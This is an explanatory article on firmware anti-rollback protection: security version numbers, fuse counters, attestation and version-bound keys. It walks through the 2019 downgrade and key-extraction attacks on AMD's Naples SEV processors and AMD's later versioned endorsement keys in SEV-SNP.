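# Anti-rollback fuses and downgrade attacks on patched attestation firmware

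## How a minimum firmware version is enforced

Firmware is the software in a chip or circuit board that starts before the operating system and keeps running beneath it. It loads the first code, sets up memory, protects cryptographic keys and, on many server processors, isolates customers' programs from one another. Firmware ships with flaws, which manufacturers fix in later releases. In a downgrade attack, also called a rollback attack, an attacker replaces the current firmware with an older release that the manufacturer signed, then exploits a flaw that the newer release had fixed.

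Downgrade attacks do the most damage when someone relies on the chip remotely. Many chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement of their identity and the firmware they are running. The verifier, the party that checks this statement, may be a cloud customer or a manufacturer's update service. Researchers have also proposed that states use attestation to check what a treaty partner's AI chips are running, in which case the chips' owner has a reason to downgrade them. The common defence is a minimum version, the lowest firmware version that a device will start or a verifier will accept.

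### Why a valid signature does not stop a downgrade

The first code a chip runs is its boot ROM, which is fixed at the factory and can't be patched. PSA Certified (2023), a security certification scheme for connected devices, describes the usual boot sequence in its model for device makers. The boot ROM uses a public key to check the maker's signature on the next piece of code, and runs that code only if the check passes. That code checks the piece after it, and so on up towards the operating system. The matching private key never goes onto the device. If an attacker changes one byte of the signed code, the signature check fails and the boot stops.

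Such a signature proves who issued the image and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether anyone has later found a flaw in it. Suppose a maker signs release 2.1, finds a serious flaw a year later, and signs release 2.2 to fix it. The signature on 2.1 is still valid, and copies of that release remain on download servers and old devices. The maker could retire the signing key, but then devices would reject every image signed with it, including sound ones.

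To load an old image, an attacker doesn't need to forge anything, only to control the path by which firmware reaches the chip. In the threat model of CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, that path may be a flash memory, a recovery interface or a server from which the machine boots over the network. The specification was written for Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip designers build into larger processors. According to PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, attackers typically try to undo updates because exploiting a well-known flaw in old firmware is significantly easier than finding a flaw in new firmware.

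The signature does not guarantee freshness. The Update Framework's *Security*, a guidance page for designers of software-update systems, describes freshness as never accepting files older than those already seen and recognising when something may be blocking updates. Both require some kind of memory, either in the device or in whoever checks on it.

The device usually records a security version number, which the maker raises only when a release fixes a flaw that a downgrade could exploit. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a design note for Arm's open-source microcontroller firmware, separates this number from the ordinary release number. Suppose releases 2.0 and 2.1 both carry security version 4, and release 2.2, which fixes a security flaw, carries 5. An operator who dislikes a change in 2.1 can go back to 2.0, because the security version is the same. Once the device has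 recorded the 5 from release 2.2, it can't go back to either. The design note also allows a maker to use the release number for both purposes, but then an operator can't go back from 2.1 to 2.0 once the device has recorded 2.1. Whichever number the maker uses must be in the signed part of the image. Otherwise an attacker could change the 4 in an old image to a 5 and pass the check.

### What attestation adds

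Secure boot keeps unsigned code off a device, but it doesn't show anyone outside the device what firmware is running. Attestation does, and in PSA Certified's model it builds on the boot sequence. As each component loads, the previously loaded code computes its hash, a short digest that changes if any byte of the component changes, and records it with the component's version and signer. When a verifier later sends a challenge, a service in the trusted part of the firmware combines the challenge with the boot record and signs the result with an attestation key that only this service can use. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the record with its list of acceptable firmware.

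The challenge should contain a nonce, a random value that the verifier uses once. Without it, a device that ran good firmware in March could save its report and present it in June. The report also contains the device's security lifecycle state, such as whether someone has opened it for debugging. PSA Certified requires that a device cannot sign with the attestation key while it is in a debug state that exposes its trusted core.

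An attestation describes one boot, and the verifier decides separately whether the reported firmware is acceptable. The service that signs attestations is itself firmware. If an old release has a flaw that lets an attacker take over this service, the boot code still records the release correctly, but the attacker can have the genuine key sign a false record. Checking reported versions then gives little protection, so the minimum must be enforced somewhere the attacker's code cannot reach.

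### In the device, in the key, or at the verifier

A device can store the minimum version number itself. Its boot code compares that number with the security version number in a new image and refuses to run the image if the image's number is lower. The check needs no network connection or outside party. The hard part is storing the minimum where an attacker cannot lower it. Ban distinguishes two cases. If the running image sits in on-chip memory that attackers cannot rewrite, and the boot loader trusts that image, the loader can compare the new image's version with the running image's. If the image sits in a separate flash chip, someone with physical access can replace it with an older image, including its version number, so the device needs its own copy of the number in a monotonic counter, a stored value that can rise but never fall.

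Designers can build such counters from fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that a chip can set but never reset. PSA Certified's guidance also lists on-chip flash that only the trusted firmware can access, separate security chips, and flash products with replay protection. If the counter is on a separate chip, an attacker with physical access to the board can tamper with the wires between the two chips, so they need shared secrets, typically installed at the factory, to protect the traffic. The guidance also allows keeping the record in the cloud, but calls this impractical for most deployments. All of these depend on the version comparison running correctly, which owners of games consoles and microcontrollers have managed to prevent.

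A verifier can also enforce a minimum version by requiring a signature from a version-bound key, which the chip derives from both its own secret and its firmware version. Version 7 and version 10 on the same chip therefore sign with different keys. The device may still be able to start version 7, but a verifier that requires a signature from this chip's version-10 key will reject everything version 7 can produce, even if an attacker controls version 7 completely and writes "10" into the report. AMD's server processors use keys of this kind, built on a one-way chain of hashes. The protection fails if someone extracts the root secret, the value in the chip's fuses from which the attestation keys derive, because they can then compute the key for any version.

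The verifier can also apply its own rule to the versions that devices report. Microsoft's Azure Sphere, a platform for connected devices, combined this with fuses. PennyO (2020) explains in *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* that every device had to attest every 24 hours to obtain the certificates it needed for online services. A device with an invalid report or a bad signature got no certificates. A device whose software was genuine but no longer trusted got a certificate that only let it download newer software, and it attested again after updating.

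The verifier's rule is more flexible than a fuse. Microsoft could withdraw trust from a single binary, a single release or a range of releases, and could presumably reverse the decision the next day, whereas a blown fuse permanently blocks every release before a given point. But the rule affects only devices that need the verifier's approval. A device that never contacts the verifier can keep running its old firmware, and so can one that an attacker has bought to study.

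### A device that runs version 10 and accepts version 7

The running version is the security version number of the firmware now loaded. It is easy to confuse with the minimum version, especially when an attestation reports only the running version. In CHIPS Alliance's example for Caliptra, a release can have a running version of 10 and a minimum of 7. A device running that release has the number 7 in its fuses, so it will start version 7 or later and reject version 6.

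A maker raises the security version only for a fix that matters, so the step from 7 to 8 means that somebody considered a flaw in version 7 worth blocking. The device in the example does not have that flaw today, but reinstalling version 7 would bring it back, and the boot code would allow it. A verifier that receives a genuine attestation for version 10 therefore cannot tell from it what the device could be running later. The verifier has to request a new attestation after every restart, or learn the minimum version as well as the running one.

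CHIPS Alliance argues that the gap between the running version and the fused minimum is useful. Deployers can roll a release out in stages and commit to it once they trust it, and anyone who reads the fuses learns only the minimum, not which version is running. Caliptra's own core firmware has no such gap, because the fuses automatically follow the image's version. Other components can have a separate, lower minimum, and their signed manifest lists both numbers. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows no gap. It protects enclaves, which are programs that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, and starts an enclave only if its version equals the latest one on record. It rejects older versions and any newer version that has not come through the proper update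 procedure. The attestation report includes the version, so a verifier that trusts the system learns both the running version and the minimum, which are the same number here.

### Counting with fuses

A fuse starts at 0 and can change to 1 but never back, so fuses cannot count up in ordinary binary. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would require three bits to return to 0. The chip could only set the new bit, which would give 1111, or 15.

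Designers therefore burn one fuse per step and read the value by counting the burned fuses. Engineers call this a thermometer code because the burned fuses fill up from one end. A minimum of 7 is seven burned fuses in a row, and raising it to 8 burns the eighth. Eight fuses in binary could represent 256 values, but they would still allow at most eight raises, because every raise burns at least one fuse under any code.

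Microchip's *13.6 Counters* describes a 255-bit thermometer counter of this sort in the PIC32CX-BZ3 microcontroller, along with a second one for the chip's lifecycle. The first counter reads 0 with no fuses burned and 255 with all of them burned, and the chip decodes it into an 8-bit number. That number is the lowest major release number of the firmware that the device should accept. The chip copies the fuse values into registers when it powers on, as Microchip's *13.4.1 Holding Registers* describes. Whoever signs the code, whether Microchip, a third party or the customer, programs the counter. A manufacturer who burned all 255 steps evenly over twenty years could raise the minimum about once a month.

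Fuses sometimes fail, and a faulty fuse in a counter changes the minimum. An error-correcting code can't fix this because its check bits, which are computed from the data, would also be stored in fuses. Each time the minimum was raised, some check bits would have to go from 1 back to 0, which a fuse cannot do. CHIPS Alliance instead recommends using three fuses for each step and reading the step as 1 if any of them reads 1. If the minimum is 7 and two copies of the seventh fuse have failed to 0, this rule still gives 7, whereas a majority vote would give 6 and let the device start version 6 again. A single copy flipping to 1 by itself would falsely raise the minimum, but CHIPS Alliance judges that fuses are far more likely to stick at 0.

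The same choice helps if power fails during a burn, because a partly burned step cannot lower the count, and the chip completes the step the next time it starts.

Redundancy uses up fuses quickly, as these examples show. The fuse totals for the triplicate counters are simple multiplication.

| Counter | Fuses per step | Fuses in use | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchip, PIC32CX-BZ3 | 1 | 255 | 255 |
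| CHIPS Alliance, layout for Caliptra's core runtime firmware | 3 | 384 | 128 |
| CHIPS Alliance, one 32-bit component slot without copies | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| CHIPS Alliance, the same slot as in its sample configuration | 3 | 24 | 8 |

The 128-step figure comes from a separate CHIPS Alliance table of recommended fuse layouts. With a slot of only eight steps, a product with a ten-year life can raise its minimum firmware version less than once a year on average.

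Ban says that once a counter reaches its maximum, it must not roll over and no further change may be possible. A counter that wrapped from 255 to 0 would readmit every old image. A slot that ends at 32 keeps rejecting version 31 for the rest of the device's life, but if version 33 fixes a flaw in version 32, the device cannot lock version 32 out. Only a version-bound key or a verifier's rule can then distinguish the two versions. CHIPS Alliance expects running out of fuses to be rare, because a maker can issue releases with higher running versions without burning a fuse for each. PSA Certified advises including enough bits at the design stage for all the updates expected over the product's supported life. PennyO says Microsoft blew fuses on Azure Sphere only when necessary.

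When the maker saves a fuse by not using one for a fix, the device can still start the previous version.

### Raising the minimum automatically or on command

A minimum firmware version gives no protection if it never rises, so a person or an automated process must decide when to raise it. PSA Certified recognises two methods for the check in the boot ROM.

With automatic raising, the boot ROM updates the stored number as soon as a newer image passes all the boot checks, so attackers have no interval in which the old version still works. But these checks test only the signature and version, not whether the firmware works properly. Suppose a device moves from version 7 to version 8, starts normally, and two days later begins dropping its network connection under load. The device will not start version 7, even if that image is still in its flash memory, intact and properly signed. If the boot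 ROM can tell a deliberate restart from a crash, PSA Certified allows it to delay raising the number after a crash and fall back to the last good version, but this helps only with images that fail immediately.

The maker then has to fix a bad release by issuing a new one. MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, suggests that the maker can repackage the earlier firmware under a higher version number. This works, and a maker in a hurry might well do it, but it also brings back any flaw the bad release had fixed, under a version number that every device accepts.

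When a device raises the minimum on command, it installs version 8 but keeps the minimum at 7 until a management service sends a message that version 8 has shown no faults. Until then, either the operator or an attacker can return the device to version 7. PSA Certified requires the device to be able to authenticate the sender with cryptography at least as strong as that on the firmware images, and to reject replayed messages. An attacker who cannot forge the message may still block it. PSA Certified counts this as a denial-of-service risk, and MITRE adds that the device would never accept the new firmware and would not begin operating. The outcome MITRE describes seems to apply only to designs that do not run the new release until the message arrives. If the device already runs the new release while it waits, blocking the message gives the attacker more time in which to downgrade it.

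Raising the minimum version by command also depends on someone being willing to give the command. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version* describes a programming interface for accelerators through which the user flashes an image, reads the security version from the fuses and then sets it to match the image. An owner who wants to keep the old firmware available can skip the last step.

Several designs fall between these methods. Ban's boot loader, where it supports rollback, raises the counter only after the new software has run on trial and passed a health check, which may require a second restart. Caliptra's component manifests let the maker decide when to raise the minimum. A signed release specifies the new minimum, and the boot ROM burns the fuses to match. PSA Certified recommends keeping two copies of the firmware where there is memory for them, so that a bootable image is always present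 until the raised minimum revokes it. Android's Verified Boot, the start-up check on Android phones, works with such pairs. It stores one number for each group of components and accepts an image only if each of the image's numbers is at least as high as the stored one. In its documentation's example, slot A holds an image numbered 42 and 101, and slot B holds one numbered 43 and 103. While the stored numbers are 42 and 101, either slot can boot. If they rise to 43 and 103, slot A can't boot until it receives a newer image.

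An attacker could use any method for raising the minimum version to disable the device. The Update Framework describes the equivalent attack on update servers, called a fast-forward attack, in which the attacker raises the version number so high that every genuine update looks like a downgrade. On a chip with fuses, the damage would be permanent. Caliptra limits the risk by burning fuses only from its boot ROM, before any updatable code has run, and only when signed images authorize it. PSA Certified adds that a device should never set the minimum above the version of the newest available image. Mistakes are still possible, and the only way to recover from one is a new release with a security version at least as high as the number in the fuses. Because of these risks, MITRE advises designers to consider carefully whether they want rollback protection at all.

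For most products, it is probably better to wait a while before raising the minimum version, since bad updates are common and the maker usually shares its customers' interest in retiring old firmware. But if the device's owner is the suspected attacker, they can exploit any step they are able to postpone. It is then safer to raise the minimum automatically, or have the maker's signed release trigger the increase, even though this occasionally strands a device.

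### Frozen devices and old data

A minimum version stored in a device prevents downgrades but doesn't force the device to update. In what The Update Framework calls an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting files that the client has already seen, so the client stays unaware of newer ones. For example, a device might be at version 7 with a minimum of 7 while its owner or network blocks versions 8, 9 and 10. The fuses still work as designed, but each new minimum arrives only with the new firmware, so the device stays as vulnerable as one downgraded from version 10 to version 7.

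Detecting a freeze requires a clock or an outside party. The Update Framework's principle is that trust should expire unless someone renews it, so that a missed renewal serves as a warning. Azure Sphere's certificates expired after 24 hours, and a device on distrusted firmware could renew only the one that let it update. Version-bound keys also help, provided the verifier has stopped accepting signatures from the old key, because a frozen device cannot produce the newer one. A verifier with an up-to-date rule rejects version 7 whether the device was downgraded or frozen.

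State replay restores old data without changing the firmware. Wilde and colleagues describe the problem for enclaves, which cannot keep data internally when they stop, so they store it encrypted in memory that the attacker controls. The key depends on the device and the enclave's code, so nobody else can read or alter the file, but an attacker can still save a copy and restore it later. In a car that sells a feature by the hour, an owner could copy the file with a full balance, use up the hours and then restore it. The file would decrypt correctly because the enclave is the right one, at the right version.

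The remedy is again a monotonic counter, but this one tracks the data. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the encrypted file. When it loads the file, it compares the saved value with the counter. If the file contains 41 and the counter is at 42, somebody has restored an old copy. PSA Certified also requires replay protection for secure storage, along with privacy and integrity.

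The minimum version is itself stored data, so an attacker could try to roll it back along with the firmware. If a device kept it in ordinary flash, an attacker could copy the entire memory while the minimum was 7 and write the copy back after the minimum had risen to 10. The boot code would then find firmware version 7 and a minimum of 7, and start the old firmware. Wilde and colleagues prevent this by keeping their record of the latest versions in a replay-protected memory block, a region that standard flash storage parts provide. Fuses prevent it because a burned fuse cannot be restored to its earlier state.

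## The 2019 downgrade of AMD's first EPYC servers

AMD's first EPYC server processors, code-named Naples, did not enforce a minimum version of the firmware that produced their attestations. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, showed that a patched Naples machine would accept an older release. They used a flaw in such releases to extract the private keys that identified three of these processors as genuine. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the fix gave cloud customers almost no protection.

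### What SEV promised a cloud customer

A cloud provider usually runs many customers on one server, each in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. The provider's hypervisor, the program that manages these machines, can normally read all their memory. AMD designed Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) to prevent this. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so the hypervisor can read only scrambled data.

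Kaplan, Powell and Woller (2021), in *AMD Memory Encryption*, a white paper that AMD first issued in 2016, assume an attacker who can run malware in the hypervisor and may even have physical access to the memory chips. They write that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not read the data in a customer's virtual machine. They exclude denial of service, since a provider can always switch a machine off.

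Encryption alone can't provide this, because the provider could alter the virtual machine before starting it, or never turn SEV on. The customer needs evidence from something the provider does not control. In SEV that is the security processor, a small Arm processor on the same silicon as the main cores, with its own private memory. It runs firmware that AMD writes and signs, and it creates the memory keys. The hypervisor has to go through it to start a protected machine, move one to another server or open one for debugging.

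To start a virtual machine, the customer sends the provider an image that contains no secrets, along with a policy that limits what the provider may do with the machine. The security processor encrypts the image in memory and sends the customer a hash of it over an encrypted channel. If the hash is correct, the customer sends back a secret, usually the key to an encrypted disk, and the machine starts work. The provider relays all these messages, so the customer is safe only if the other end of the channel is an AMD security processor running sound firmware.

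### The chain from the chip to AMD

The channel begins with a Diffie-Hellman key, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret over a line that others can read. A series of signatures links this key to AMD. The lifetimes below come from AMD's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization API* (2020), which specifies the commands the security processor accepts.

| Key | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
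| Platform Diffie-Hellman key | Sets up the channel with the customer | While the server belongs to its cloud |
| Platform endorsement key | Signs the Diffie-Hellman key | While the server belongs to its cloud |
| Chip endorsement key | Signs the platform endorsement key | The life of the chip |
| AMD signing key | Signs the chip endorsement key | The life of the product line |
| AMD root key | Signs the AMD signing key | The life of the product line |

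AMD holds the private halves of the signing key and the root key. The highest key inside the server is the chip endorsement key, which the chip computes from the root secret in its fuses. This secret is different in every chip and is separate from AMD's root key. To check a server, the customer gets the chip's identifier from the provider, downloads the matching certificate from AMD, and verifies each signature up to the root key.

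If every signature was valid, the customer knew that a genuine SEV-capable chip had authenticated the channel. But the certificate for the chip endorsement key contained no information about the firmware, so the customer could not reliably tell which release was running when the chip signed.

In an optional second chain, the provider's own certificate authority signs the platform endorsement key to show who owns the server. This chain doesn't protect against a dishonest provider, because the provider controls that authority.

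### Old firmware and a permanent key

When a Naples server starts, the security processor's boot ROM checks AMD's signature on a small operating system and runs it. The operating system then checks and loads the SEV firmware. Buhren and his co-authors found a flaw in the operating system's signature check that let them load SEV firmware they had modified. CTS Labs, an Israeli security firm, had reported similar flaws in 2018, and newer versions of the operating system no longer had them.

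The boot ROM checked the operating system's signature but not its version, so anyone who could rewrite the flash memory holding the server's firmware could reinstall the flawed release. On some manufacturers' boards, an administrator could do this remotely through the ordinary update process.

AMD's specification included a version check, but it didn't prevent downgrades. An operating system on the main cores can ask the security processor to load new SEV firmware, and the current firmware accepts only the same build or a newer one. Firmware loaded this way stays active only until the next reset. The server then starts again from flash, where the owner can store an older release.

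The researchers could extract the chip endorsement key once they controlled the SEV firmware, because that firmware computes the key from a fuse secret that the security processor's operating system passes to it. They extracted the keys of three processors and proved it by producing signatures that verified against AMD's certificates. They left the details of the method out of the paper.

The other fault was that the endorsement key was computed from the root secret without the firmware version, so a chip had the same key under every release. Anyone who copied the key while a server ran the flawed operating system could keep signing as that chip after the update, for as long as AMD's certificate for the key remained valid.

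Each fault would have done less harm without the other. If AMD had given Naples a fused minimum version but kept the permanent key, updated chips would have refused the flawed release. An attacker could still have used a key stolen before the update, or bought a chip that had never been updated. If Naples had instead used version-bound keys but still started old releases, a downgrade would have yielded only an old key, which customers could have refused. Because Naples had both faults, an attacker could steal the key from any chip at any time and keep using it.

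### One chip's key and another chip's customers

A customer who rents a virtual machine doesn't know which physical chip should host it. The provider supplies the chip's identifier, and the customer's check passes for any chip that AMD has certified. An attacker who extracts a key from one processor can therefore use it against customers whose data is on another.

Buhren and colleagues describe how a provider could fake SEV. It needs a single extracted key, which could come from a processor bought for the purpose. The provider makes up its own platform keys, signs them with the extracted key, and presents that processor's identifier, so the customer's verification succeeds. The provider already has the image, so it can also compute the hash the customer expects. The customer then sends the disk key to the provider, even though the virtual machine may be running on a server with no SEV at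 all. The researchers suggest money as one motive. Hypervisors save memory by storing identical pages from different customers only once, which encryption with separate keys prevents. A provider could charge extra for SEV, leave it off and fit more customers on each server.

The migration attack works even against an honest provider whose servers are all up to date, so patching is not enough to stop it. Cloud providers routinely move virtual machines between servers. The security processor on the source server checks the destination's certificates, then encrypts the memory so that only the destination can read it. A rogue administrator can name a destination that exists only as a set of certificates signed with a stolen key. The source server's firmware, working as AMD intended, then encrypts the memory for that fake destination, and the administrator can decrypt it.

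A customer can block this attack by forbidding migration in the policy, but the provider then loses its usual way of dealing with overloaded or failing hardware. Forbidding migration doesn't protect against a provider that fakes SEV, because there is then no AMD firmware to enforce the policy.

Only the third attack requires downgrading the server that holds the victim's data. SEV has a debugging function that decrypts a virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor, and genuine firmware runs it only if the customer's policy allows debugging. The researchers installed firmware that did not enforce the policy, and they report reading protected memory this way. They do not describe testing the other two attacks against a real cloud service, but both follow fairly directly from how SEV checks certificates, and the researchers had already shown that their extracted keys produced valid signatures.

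### Revoking AMD's root key

AMD told the researchers that it could not update the boot ROM, but that a firmware update could change a fuse setting that determines which key the boot ROM uses to check firmware. AMD had signed the Naples firmware with its root key. If it switched the chips to another key and re-signed current releases with that key, the chips would reject every older release. This is a crude form of minimum version check, but it would have stopped the downgrade on any chip that received the update.

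Buhren and his co-authors give two reasons why this would not have restored trust in Naples. A customer can't tell whether a given server has switched. An endorsement key extracted before the switch also remains valid afterwards, because the chip computes it from the same root secret. A provider that wanted to steal a key could leave one old processor without the update.

Replacing the root key in the certificate chain as well would not help much. AMD would have to certify its existing chips again under the new root, and each would still have its old endorsement key. AMD cannot tell which keys someone has copied, so it would certify stolen ones too. It can revoke a chip's certificate once it learns of a theft. The researchers gave AMD the keys they had extracted so that it could do so, but an attacker is unlikely to disclose stolen keys.

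The researchers found no sign that AMD had switched keys. They examined ten firmware files from five circuit board makers. About a year after AMD had received reports of the flaws, the latest updates still contained operating systems signed with the same key as the flawed version.

After a later extraction by a different method, the security specialist Atul Payapilly proposed that each provider keep a list of the endorsement keys of the processors it runs. A customer would then reject a key from a chip bought elsewhere. According to TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors*, Buhren confirmed that this would work but noted that the customer would have to trust the provider. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about a single rogue employee, but SEV had promised protection from the provider too.

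### A minimum version that the suspect firmware enforces

The policy that a customer sends with a virtual machine can include a minimum version of the SEV interface. According to AMD's specification, the SEV firmware compares this minimum with its own version when the machine starts, and returns an error if its own is lower. A downgrade defence needs the verifier to apply such a rule, but here the customer only sets the minimum, and the firmware that may have been downgraded checks it.

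Unmodified version 0.16 firmware rejects a customer's request for version 0.17, but an attacker can modify it to skip the comparison, or to report 0.17 and continue. The check therefore detects a provider that forgot to update, but not one that deliberately downgraded. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need AMD's firmware, because a program on an ordinary server can report any version number.

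The setting also couldn't reliably exclude known flaws, even on honest servers, because it holds only a major and a minor version number. AnandTech's *Vulnerability in AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization for EPYC* reports that in June 2019 AMD fixed an unrelated SEV flaw in version 0.17 build 22. A customer who required at least 0.17 would also have accepted the earlier, flawed builds of 0.17. The setting didn't cover the security processor's operating system, where Buhren and his co-authors had found their flaw.

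### The redesign the researchers proposed

The researchers took it for granted that AMD's firmware would have more bugs, and looked for a design that could recover from them. Their answer was to make the endorsement key version-bound. They use a key derivation function, or KDF, which turns its inputs into a new secret that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. In place of one computation from the root secret, there are three:

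- operating-system secret = KDF(operating-system version, root secret)
- SEV secret = KDF(SEV firmware version, operating-system secret)
- chip endorsement key = KDF(SEV secret)

The boot ROM performs the first computation, and the hardware then prevents the root secret from being read again until the next start. The operating system performs the second and gives the SEV firmware only the result. In the original design, the boot ROM, the operating system and the SEV firmware could all read the root secret.

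Suppose version 7 of the operating system has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. An attacker downgrades a server to version 7, takes control and learns the version-7 secret. From it they can compute the endorsement key for version 7 combined with any SEV firmware version they choose. But they can't compute the version-8 secret, because that requires the root secret. A customer who requires version 8 asks AMD for this chip's version-8 certificate, and the attacker's key doesn't match it.

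A similar check would apply to migration. AMD's certificate for each endorsement key would list the firmware versions the key belongs to, and the source server would compare them with the minimum in the customer's policy. The version numbers would then come from AMD instead of the destination server. AMD could also refuse to issue certificates for releases it knows to be flawed.

The proposal adds code to the boot ROM, where a mistake is permanent. The researchers consider this risk manageable because the boot ROM already reads the part of the file that contains the version, and existing cryptographic hardware could do most of the new computation. AMD's certificate server would also need access to the root secrets to derive keys for every chip and every pair of versions, so a break-in there could expose the whole product line.

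The redesign binds the key to the firmware version but, like any such scheme, still lets old firmware start. It protects customers only if AMD announces which releases are flawed and nobody has broken the current one. AMD could not add the redesign to Naples because it requires a different boot ROM.

### AMD's response

AMD confirmed the flaws to the researchers and published firmware updates, much as it had responded to the CTS Labs findings a year earlier. AnandTech's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (2018) summarises the company's position then, which was that an attacker would need administrator access and that firmware patches would fix everything within weeks. That is a reasonable answer for a company that runs its own servers, since an intruder with administrator access can already do nearly anything there. But SEV's customers wanted protection from the administrator, so a patch that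 the administrator can remove does not protect them.

AMD later introduced a version-bound endorsement key as part of SEV-SNP, a successor to SEV. AMD lists SEV-SNP as a feature of EPYC processors from the third generation onwards, and has confirmed in a bulletin about a separate vulnerability that SEV-SNP is not available on Naples or the second generation.

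## AMD's attestation keys that depend on the firmware version

AMD calls the version-bound key in SEV-SNP the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. It replaced the permanent endorsement key in the third generation of EPYC server processors, code-named Milan, which AMD launched in 2021.

### A chain of eight versions

The VCEK relies on a hash chain, in which the chip hashes a secret, then hashes the result, and so on. A hash function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to reverse it, so anyone who holds one value in the chain can compute every later value but none of the earlier ones. AMD puts the highest security version at the start of the chain, so higher versions need fewer hashes.

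Take a chip whose firmware can have versions 0 to 7.

| Firmware version | Times the chip hashes the root secret | Versions whose values this firmware can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 to 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 and 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 0 |

When this chip starts version 5, its boot ROM hashes the root secret twice and passes the result to that firmware. Version 5 can hash that value once more to get the value for version 4, and so on down to version 0. To get the value for version 6, it would have to invert the hash function.

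A server owner who reinstalls a flawed version 5 of the firmware and takes control of it can sign attestation reports as any version from 0 to 5, but not as version 6.

Like AMD's design, the redesign that Buhren and his co-authors proposed in 2019 would have kept version 5 from signing as version 6. But it mixed the version number and the secret in a single step, so version 6 could not have computed the key for version 5. AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older keys so that a server can carry secrets over from an old version to the current one, according to its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), which defines the security processor's commands and reports. A virtual machine can ask the security processor for a key derived from the VCEK and use it to encrypt its disk. After an update from version 5 to version 6, the virtual machine requests the version-5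 key, decrypts the disk, and encrypts it again with the version-6 key. If the owner later goes back to version 5, the old firmware can't compute the key that opens the disk.

The drawback is that a flaw in version 6 also exposes the version-5 key and any data still encrypted with it, whereas under the 2019 proposal it would have exposed only version 6's keys.

### Three chains on a Milan server

A real server has several pieces of firmware, each with its own version. Shen and Qin (2026) reverse engineered the arrangement on Milan in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Above the boot ROM are three layers that AMD can update: the security processor's boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode, low-level code inside the main processor cores. Each layer has its own hash chain and an 8-bit security version from 0 to 255.

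The computation runs as follows, where *b* is the boot loader's version and H is the hash function:

1. The boot ROM treats the root secret as the value for boot loader version 255 and hashes it 255 − *b* times. The result is the value for version *b*.
2. It locks the root secret and erases the values for all versions above *b*.
3. It puts a block of zeros in front of the value for *b* and hashes the two together. The result, H(zeros, value for *b*), becomes the start of the SNP firmware's chain.
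4. It gives the boot loader this starting value, along with the first chain's value for version *b* − 1, from which the boot loader can compute older keys.
5. The same calculation repeats for the SNP firmware's version and then for the microcode's, and the final result yields the VCEK.

The zeros in step 3 keep the chains from sharing values. Without them, the SNP chain for boot loader version 5 would start with the plain hash of the version-5 value. That hash is also the first chain's value for version 4, so firmware that should have only one of the two values would get both.

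In the toy chip, with boot loader version 5 and SNP firmware version 3, the chip hashes the root secret twice, hashes once more to move to the second chain, and then hashes four times. On Milan, SNP firmware version 24, which includes AMD's December 2024 fix, requires 231 hashes in its own chain, one fewer than version 23, which lacks the fix.

The number of components varies. AMD's specification gives Milan and its successor Genoa a fourth version field, for the security processor's operating system. Shen and Qin show no separate operating system layer on Milan, where the boot loader stays in memory and does the privileged work. The fifth-generation EPYC processors, code-named Turin, have an additional field for a component that AMD calls FMC.

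As in the 2019 proposal, an attacker who controls one layer can claim any version for the layers that load after it. A customer who requires SNP firmware version 24 but accepts any boot loader is protected against old SNP firmware but not against an old boot loader, so the customer has to set a minimum version for each component.

The customer also has to compare the components one at a time. On Milan and Genoa, AMD packs the versions into a single 64-bit number with the microcode in the highest byte. Suppose the minimum is microcode 219 and SNP firmware 24, and a server reports 220 and 23. If the verifier compares the packed numbers as a whole, the server passes even though its SNP firmware is too old.

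### Why version 255 is as good as the root secret

The first chain applies no hash for version 255, so its value for that version is the root secret. The boot ROM locks the secret before a version 255 boot loader starts, but the boot loader would receive the start of the second chain for version 255 and the first chain's value for version 254. It could compute every key the chip can ever have from those two values.

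AMD therefore can't treat 255 as an ordinary release number. AMD couldn't recover from a flaw in a boot loader with that number, because it would have no higher number to move to and the attacker could sign as every version. Even before AMD reaches 255, an attacker who could make a chip run their own boot loader labelled 255 could sign as every version without reading the fuses. The scheme depends on the boot ROM's signature check as much as on the secrecy of the root secret, and it gives no protection once someone extracts that secret, as researchers did in 2021 and 2026.

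In the later chains, the top value gives access to fewer keys. SNP firmware numbered 255 could compute the key for any SNP firmware version, but only in combination with the boot loader version that started it or an older one.

AMD is unlikely to run out of SNP firmware version numbers soon. Its security bulletins list version 23 for Milan in October 2024 and version 27 in July 2025. At that pace, the remaining 228 numbers would last about forty years, and using them burns no fuses. The microcode may be closer to its limit. If its version field holds the last byte of AMD's microcode revision number, as seems likely, the main Milan model had reached 222 out of a maximum of 255 by July 2025.

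### Current, committed, reported and launch versions

A guest (AMD's word for a customer's virtual machine) can request an attestation report at any time and include 64 bytes of its own data, such as a nonce. Each report contains four sets of firmware versions. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a talk for Linux developers, explains what a customer should do with each set.

| Version in the report | What it records | Powell's advice to the customer |
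|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware now running | Treat it as information |
| Committed | The lowest version the host can return to | Ask whether it fixes every flaw you care about |
| Reported | The version whose key signed the report | Use it to find the matching certificate |
| Launch | The current version when the guest started | Ask whether you mind that the guest once ran on it |

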